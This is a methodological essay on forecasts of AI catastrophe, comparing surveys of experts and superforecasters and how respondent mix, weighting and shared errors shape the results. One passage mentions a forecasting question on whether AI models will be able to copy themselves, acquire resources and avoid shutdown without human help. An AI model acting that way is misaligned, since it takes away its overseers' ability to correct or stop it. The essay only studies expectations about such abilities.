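Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, reports the following medians. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction includes cases where the population falls below 5,000.

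| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The groups' forecasts for the period to 2100 differ by a factor of nearly six on catastrophe and eight on extinction. The experts' medians come from only about 30 people.

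The organisers rewarded participants for persuading others, but four months of discussion barely changed anyone's mind. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions about a future so distant that they would never be confronted with the answer. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Some participants gave a more practical explanation. One recalled that teammates often took more than a week to give feedback, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning.

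For questions about dates after 2030, the organisers could not wait for the answers before paying people, so they used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards participants for predicting the forecasts of other experts and superforecasters. People who predicted these forecasts well gave lower estimates of risk. The best-scoring fifth of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts.

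This would favour the lower numbers if people who predict other people's forecasts well also predict the world well. But the best-scoring fifth of the experts was only five people. Both groups were also about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts, so the superforecasters' advantage came entirely from predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may simply know one another's views, because they are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts.

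### The first 38 answers

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

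Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group had given to each of the four AI results that the institute highlights.

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
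| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Each of the four results favours the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Together they probably don't favour the experts by much more than a single result does, because all four depend on how fast language models improved. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but this assumes the results are independent, which is the same mistake as treating ten benchmarks as ten seed questions.

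The climate questions also make the AI experts' lead less impressive. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. It actually cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air, and the experts were again further off. Specialists in both fields expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but their forecasts were closer only in AI. The AI experts' better forecasts may therefore come partly from a general tendency of specialists to expect fast progress in their own field.

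Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all forecasts did better than individual participants. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

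A rule that always predicts no change will score perfectly on catastrophes every year until one happens. Questions on which that rule does well can identify people who exaggerate, but not people who would foresee a disaster. This is a serious problem for anyone using the scores to choose experts on catastrophe.

The institute compared each participant's accuracy with their long-run estimates. For every risk it examined, the correlation was close to zero and not statistically significant. The people who did best on the 38 questions were not noticeably more or less worried about AI than those who did worst. This also weakens the argument from reciprocal scoring, because if less worried people were better forecasters, we would expect some sign of it in these results.

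A correlation near zero doesn't prove that forecasting skill is irrelevant to long-run risk. Thirty-eight questions give only a rough measure of skill, and random error in the scores pushes any correlation towards zero. The scores also appear to combine questions about AI, climate and nuclear weapons, although a participant's record on the AI questions is presumably the most relevant.

Short-term questions might be more useful if they were chosen for their bearing on the risk. In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried participants, all of them experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their views the most. Suppose someone puts the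 risk at 10% and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. She would raise her estimate to 30% if it happened and lower it to 5% if it didn't (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%). Asking about that event is worthwhile because the answer would change her estimate of the risk, whereas a question that would leave her at 10% either way could only measure her forecasting skill.

### A panel that answers every month

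Since June 2025, the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which sends the same people five or six forecasting questions about once a month and will continue for at least three years. Unlike a one-off tournament, it can show how people respond to being wrong. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys.

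The panel's eligibility rule is unusual because it depends on influence. Murphy and colleagues wanted the experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult, and drew them from four communities:

- computer scientists, including highly cited AI researchers of different ages and the authors of top-rated conference papers
- economists who are prominent in general or for their work on AI and technology
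- industry staff who had contributed to leading models or worked at well-funded AI companies
- research staff at institutions that lead the discussion of AI policy

They added people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the 100 most influential people in AI, and let invited experts recommend others, which produced 172 more invitations. Recommended people had to meet the requirements of another category or have enough academic citations. This rule removed only seven of those who enrolled.

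This approach suits a study of what governments are likely to hear, but it is less clearly a way to find good forecasters, since an economist may be famous for something other than forecasting.

People in industry were much harder to recruit than policy experts.

| Community | People on the full list | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
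| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

(These add up to 280. The other panellists presumably came through recommendations and similar routes.)

Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of the people invited but 8% of those who responded. People with ties to effective altruism, which the team defined broadly, made up 14% of the people invited and 28% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues corrected for such differences by raking, a method from opinion polling that adjusts the weight of each respondent until each group's share is close to its share of the people invited. In the weighted sample, top-laboratory staff made up 16% and people with ties to effective altruism 12%. The main results hardly changed, though raking can only correct for characteristics that the team could observe.

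The panel also includes 60 of the 67 superforecasters invited. They come from a company called Good Judgment, and most qualified by finishing in the top 2% in a year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The public sample has about 1,400 people, mostly especially engaged participants from the institute's earlier studies. Murphy and colleagues weight the public's answers to match the US population, but people who enjoy long forecasting surveys probably differ from that population in other ways.

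Experts get $2,000 for a full year and superforecasters get $1,000. Accurate forecasts can also win prizes, which use proper scoring rules so that forecasters do best by answering honestly. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each of the first surveys, about twice as long as the median expert.

LEAP's earliest questions closed at the end of 2025, and the institute does not seem to have published a full accuracy report like the one for the tournament. But there is an early sign that experts may be underestimating progress on benchmarks, as they did in the tournament.

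One such question uses a measure from METR, which tests how long a task AI systems can complete in software, judged by the time a skilled human would need. The survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) opened on 20 April 2026, when the best system could handle 90-minute tasks with 80% reliability. The median expert expected that to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. The question remains open until the end of the year, but most of the progress expected over eight months had appeared in under three weeks.

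About half of all results should be above the median forecast, so a final figure above it won't prove that experts are badly calibrated. A better test is how often results exceed values that experts gave only a 25% chance of being exceeded, and it should cover topics where different causes drive the results. LEAP also includes questions about electricity use, investment, drug discovery and the share of working hours in which people use AI. Experts could greatly underestimate progress on benchmarks but correctly predict, or even overestimate, how fast companies adopt the technology.

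Some of LEAP's long-term questions will never have a factual answer, so the Forecasting Research Institute uses the panel's future opinions instead. One question asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. Murphy and colleagues reported the average answers as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. A commenter on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* objected that the wording left out that each scenario only had to be the closest match to reality, and the institute agreed to correct this. More fundamentally, the commenter argued that someone who is almost certain that 30% of panellists will choose "slow" should give the same answer, 30%, as someone who thinks that result is only slightly more likely than not. The answer is a predicted share of votes, so a researcher who treats it as a probability may attribute to the experts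 a belief they never expressed.

### For and against superforecasters

Superforecasters' strongest qualification is that they have been tested repeatedly. Their advantage in geopolitical forecasting lasted for several years, which luck can't easily explain. They have practiced distinguishing a 2% chance from a 10% chance, whereas the security officials Friedman surveyed were wrong about a quarter of the things they felt certain of. Superforecasters are also not a group of people who chose careers in AI safety because they were worried about AI. On the tournament's short-term questions, they were about as accurate as specialists answering questions in their own fields.

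Superforecasters also seem willing to change their minds. In 2022, they were more sceptical than experts about AI progress. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, they raised their LEAP estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as experts did. They now expect AI systems to complete eight-hour tasks reliably by 2028, while the median expert expects this by 2030.

The case against them is that their record comes from other kinds of questions. Hadshar notes that there is little evidence that their accuracy extends to technical subjects like AI, to distant dates, or to events unlike anything in the past. They did worse than the AI experts when AI broke with past trends. Starting from how often something has happened before works very well for elections and border disputes, but it gives little guidance on an event that has never happened.

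Nobody can check their very low probabilities either, because a disaster that doesn't happen barely favours the lower of two estimates. With estimates of 3% and 0.38%, like the two groups' figures for extinction from AI, it would take about 112 independent cases without a disaster to favour the lower one by 20 to 1. Estimates of small probabilities also depend on how people express them. In a public survey linked to the tournament, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction by about six orders of magnitude. An institute employee thought tournament participants would be less affected, but added that researchers have hardly studied forecasts of such low probabilities.

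Underestimating AI progress explains only part of the superforecasters' low estimates. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour, or to transform the economy as much, would exist by 2070. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. Among the AI experts, it rose from 2% to 6%. The gap narrowed only from a factor of nine to six, so most of the disagreement is about what happens after such systems exist. Benchmark questions can't test forecasts about that.

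A researcher could rely more on superforecasters for questions with many past cases, such as how often governments act on warnings, and more on AI experts for questions about what new AI systems will be able to do. Neither group has a track record that justifies relying on it for the final step, whether these developments would lead to human extinction.

The tournament's next questions close in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%, so the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he has, but the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1 if he hasn't.

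## How the mix of respondents changes the answer

Between November 2012 and May 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2016) put the same questions to four groups for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. The forecasts are out of date because they predate every large language model, but the survey still shows clearly how much a result can depend on whom the researchers invite.

Müller and Bostrom sent their survey to four groups. The first had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most of its members did no technical work, and many distrusted claims of easy progress. The second had attended two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in Oxford. The third consisted of members of a Greek professional association that admits only published AI researchers, and the fourth of the 100 most-cited living AI authors.

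Respondents estimated when AI would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They then assumed that such AI would exist one day and divided a probability of 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, the worst being existential catastrophe.

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Year by which such AI is 50% likely (median) | Chance of existential catastrophe (mean) |
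|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of AI conference | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek association | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |
| Everyone | 170 of about 549 | 31% | 2040 | 18% |

The AGI conferences supplied 42% of the replies, so they strongly influence the bottom row, which combines all four groups. The median for the 50% point is 2040 both in the AGI group and overall, compared with 2048 to 2050 in the other three groups. Müller and Bostrom also asked how likely AI was to greatly surpass humans within 30 years of matching them. The median answer was 90% in the AGI group, between 50% and 60% in the other three, and 75% overall.

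The AGI group was so prominent because its members were the most likely to reply. If all four groups had replied at the same rate, with the same average answers, the mean for existential catastrophe would have been about 12%. (Weighting the four averages by the number of replies gives 17%, not the published 18%, perhaps because of rounding or skipped questions. Anyone who belonged to two groups also counts in both.)

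Müller and Bostrom describe the gap on catastrophe as one between "theoretical" and "technical" groups, and they put the AGI conferences on the theoretical side. But they also report that the vast majority of people at those conferences did technical work. A clearer similarity between the two more worried groups is that both had attended meetings that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. People who travel to a meeting about the impacts and risks of AGI are often already worried about AGI.

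Some sceptics also did not take part in the survey. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, refused to answer what he called a biased questionnaire. To find out whether others had stayed away for the same reason, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random from two of the groups and pressed them by email. The three who replied did not expect human-level AI especially late, but they are too few to show much about the other 376 non-respondents.

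### The same opinions in different proportions

The mix of respondents can greatly change a survey's result, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 100 people estimate the chance of extinction from AI, and 60 say 1% while 40 say 20%. The median is 1%. If the researcher had recruited 40 people of the first kind and 60 of the second, the median would be 20%.

| People who say 1% | People who say 20% | Median | Mean |
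|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 1% | 8.6% |
| 51 | 49 | 1% | 10.3% |
| 49 | 51 | 20% | 10.7% |
| 40 | 60 | 20% | 12.4% |

The mean changes much more smoothly than the median. Each person who says 20% instead of 1% raises the mean by 0.19 percentage points, so swapping two people in the middle of the table moves the mean by about 0.4 points and the median by 19.

Researchers often prefer the median because a few extreme answers have little effect on it. If one of the people who said 1% had said 90%, the mean would rise by almost a point and the median would normally stay the same. This helps when most people roughly agree and a handful don't, but in a pool with two large camps, the median mostly shows which camp has more members. Real answers are less cleanly divided, and people in the middle make the median shift more gradually as the mix changes. Still, the AI experts' median for extinction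 in the 2022 tournament was eight times the superforecasters', so a single median for both groups would have depended a good deal on how many of each the organisers admitted.

The mix can even change which side of a question "the experts" appear to be on. Field's survey measured agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, on a scale where 3 is neutral and higher scores mean agreement. Industry staff averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. The average for all respondents was 3.13, slightly on the side of agreement, because about two-thirds of them were academics. Weighting the three groups equally gives 2.80, slightly on the side of disagreement. Both figures are within about one standard error of neutral, so neither is good evidence of which way the field leans.

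The mix of respondents can also affect results within one panel. In the MIT-led Delphi study, only self-declared specialists rated the severity of each risk, but everyone could pick the three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 20th of 24 for severity but eighth for concern. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks come to mind more easily for people outside the field, or that the severity scale missed part of what worried them. The two questions were also different, so the change of respondents can't fully explain the gap.

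### No census of experts

Opinion pollsters deal with a lopsided sample by weighting it. They give each group the weight

weight = group's share of the population ÷ group's share of the respondents

If women are 51% of adults but 40% of respondents, weighting counts each woman's answer 1.28 times and each man's 0.82 times. This requires a reliable figure for each group's share of the population, which pollsters usually get from a census.

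Nobody has counted the world's experts on AI risk, and the Pew Research Center acknowledged that it had no population benchmark for its survey of AI experts. LEAP, the monthly forecasting panel, used its invitation list as the benchmark, which corrects for who replied but not for whom the organisers chose to invite.

The Müller and Bostrom survey shows how arbitrary an invitation list can be as a benchmark. Weighting by the number of people invited gives the 12% mentioned earlier, but the Greek association then gets 46% of the weight only because it had about 250 members. The 100 most-cited authors get 18% only because the cutoff was a round number.

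Even a complete census would solve only part of the problem, because weighting each group by its size suits a study of what a profession thinks but not an estimate of a probability. Suppose a census finds 50,000 machine-learning researchers, who put the risk at 4% on average, and 1,000 people who study AI catastrophes, who put it at 25%. The average across everyone is 4.4%. If universities then train another 50,000 machine-learning researchers with the same opinions, the average drops to 4.2%, even though nobody has learned anything new about the risk. Weighting by knowledge would avoid this, but the researcher would first need to know which group understands the question better.

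However a researcher weights the four groups in the 2012–2013 survey, the average probability of existential catastrophe falls between 6% and 24%, the lowest and highest group averages. The choice of weights doesn't matter to someone who would make the same decision at 6% as at 24%. It does matter to someone whose threshold for action is 10%, because it determines whether the average reaches that threshold.

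### Eighty people, three opinions

Adding more respondents helps less than it seems to if they have learned from the same sources. Say that each person's estimate contains an error of the same typical size, and that the errors of any two people have a correlation of *r*. With *n* people, the variance of the average is

(variance of one person's error ÷ n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

With independent errors, *r* is zero and the second factor disappears. Otherwise, the average is only as precise as one from a smaller number of independent people, which is

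n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Eighty respondents whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 80 ÷ 24.7, or about 3.2, independent ones. Ten such respondents are equivalent to 2.7, and 1,000 to 3.3. The number never exceeds 1/*r*, which here is 3.33, because averaging removes the mistakes that people make separately and leaves the ones they share.

AI researchers can easily share mistakes because they use the same textbooks, and their supervisors often had the same supervisors. Members of the AI safety community read the same essays and may have encountered the arguments in the same order. If an influential essay overstates how hard it would be to switch off an advanced system, its readers will be wrong in the same direction, and surveying more of them will make the result look more reliable without making it more accurate.

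Adding a second group helps much more than enlarging the first. If errors have a correlation of 0.3 inside each group and none between groups, ten people from each of two groups give as much information as 5.4 independent people. Even 1,000 people from one group alone would give less. This is the best statistical argument for a mixed pool, but it weakens if the groups also share errors with each other, as they will if they all follow the same news. With a correlation of 0.1 between the groups, even 40 people from each give only as much information as about 4.8 independent people.

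The 0.3 is an assumption, and nobody can measure the real figure for AI catastrophe because measuring errors requires the true answer. It can't be inferred from how much respondents agree, since people may agree because they are all right, as eighty chemists would be in saying that water boils at 100°C at sea level. A researcher could estimate *r* from seed questions, but people who make separate mistakes about next year's chip sales may still make the same mistake about extinction.

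### Four ways to combine the groups

A researcher with answers from several groups can handle them in at least four ways.

| Method | What it assumes | Existential catastrophe in the 2012–2013 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each person | Every respondent is equally informative, and the number from each group is about right | 18% |
| Equal weight for each group | The groups are equally informative, and the boundaries between them make sense | 14% |
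| Performance weights | Skill on questions with known answers carries over to catastrophe | Nobody can say, as the survey had no seed questions |
| Separate results | Readers can cope with several numbers | 18%, 24%, 6% and 8% |

Surveys and forecasts usually give each respondent equal weight, probably because this seems to avoid choosing weights. In practice, response rates and recruitment budgets then determine how much each group counts.

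Equal weight for each group avoids this but depends on how the researcher draws the groups. Müller and Bostrom thought the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors looked very similar. Merging them into one technical group, with an average of 7%, and weighting the resulting three groups equally raises the result from 14% to 16%. Equal weights also make the result more sensitive to individual answers in small groups. Field's comparison included seven safety researchers and, judging from the published percentages, about 57 academics, so each safety researcher would count as much as about eight academics.

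Weighting respondents by their past accuracy requires feedback that barely exists for AI risk, though it looks like the fairest method in principle. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the field as having "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

A report with more than one kind of respondent should first give each group's results separately, because this requires the fewest assumptions. It can then give a pooled figure and state the weights. Readers may choose the group they already agreed with, but they will know they are making a choice. A pooled figure also doesn't show whether everyone thinks the risk is moderate or half the respondents think it is enormous. In the second case, someone should find out why the groups disagree.

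### Recruiting people because they disagree

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues chose participants for their opposed views. The study was the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up to the 2022 tournament, run as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify what would change their minds. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, and an article about it appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

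Eleven participants were "skeptics", who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament and given good reasons. Nine were superforecasters and two were subject experts. The other 11 participants were "concerned" people, whom the team expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. The team found them first through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and then through a wider search for safety researchers and well-informed generalists.

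This rule produced final medians of 20% and 0.12%, which differ by a factor of about 170, compared with eight in the tournament. The definitions differ slightly, since the later study also counted a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Most of the increase in the gap comes from the concerned side, whose starting median of 25% was far above the 3% of the tournament's AI experts. So the final medians don't represent the views of experts and superforecasters in general.

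Pooling the 22 participants' forecasts would also make no sense, because neither the median nor the mean would resemble what a typical member of either group believed. At the end, the highest forecast among the skeptics was 2% and the lowest among the concerned participants was 2.4%, so the median for all 22 would be 2.2%. The mean would be about 12%.

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the suggestion, made by readers of the tournament results, that the two sides hadn't engaged with each other's arguments. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and both groups could summarise the other's case well. Yet the skeptics' median estimate only moved from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had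 reacted to GPT-4, which had just come out. The skeptics had already stayed below 1% through months of debate in the tournament, so the study recruited skeptics whom the arguments had already failed to persuade.

Different expectations about the next few years explained little of the disagreement. One of the best questions the participants found was whether evaluators would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. For one fairly typical pair, a skeptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, learning the answer would narrow the 22.7-point gap by about one point on average. This would mostly come from the concerned participant becoming slightly less worried if evaluators don't find these abilities.

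Views about the longer run explained more. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with medians of 88% and 90%. But they differed on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median forecasts of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics. The groups gave fairly similar chances, 40% and 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or a severe drop in well-being within the next thousand years.

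How much the mix matters therefore depends on the question. Replacing a panel of these skeptics with a panel of the concerned participants would raise the median for existential catastrophe by 2100 from 0.12% to 20%. It would raise the median for a bad outcome within a thousand years from 30% to 40%. For a severe drop in human well-being by 2100 because people misuse AI, it would lower the median from 4% to 2%.

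Some of the disagreement had little to do with AI. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* thought this might come from the positions themselves, because people who predict a break with the past need an argument for it, while skeptics can point to the record. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when a position requires them. The institute also noticed that skeptics met more deadlines and spent longer on each question, so recruiting people for their opinions may also have selected for temperament.

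The study also suggests how shared errors could arise. The concerned participants considered it highly informative whether at least three of five named safety researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk by 2030, and people who treat the same five researchers' views as evidence will tend to be right or wrong together. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered would not have changed their estimate at all.

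Participants in adversarial collaborations often fail to converge. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects described some change in their own or their opponents' beliefs, 24% described none, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

### What readers need to know about a pool

A response rate and the wording of the questions are not enough to judge a study with a mixed pool. Its organisers should also disclose:

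- the eligibility rule, how many people met each part of it, and who decided the doubtful cases
- a separate response rate for each group and each way of recruiting
- each group's answers to each question, with the number of people behind them and the spread
- the weights behind any pooled figure, and the result under at least one other reasonable set of weights
- what the respondents have in common, including employers, training programmes, who recommended whom, and any reading the organisers supplied
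- who paid for the study, what part the funder played, and whether respondents knew the organisers' own views
- the individual answers without names, wherever the groups are large enough to keep people anonymous

Saeri and colleagues published their data and the number of people who rated each risk, and they disclosed that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design. Müller and Bostrom also put their raw data online, so a reader who disliked their mix of respondents could try another.

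Shared influences are the hardest item on the list to document, but organisers could help by asking respondents to name the two or three people or works that most affected their estimate. If 60 of 80 respondents name the same essay, readers should treat the 80 answers as far fewer than 80 independent judgements, and the organisers can have someone check the essay's argument.
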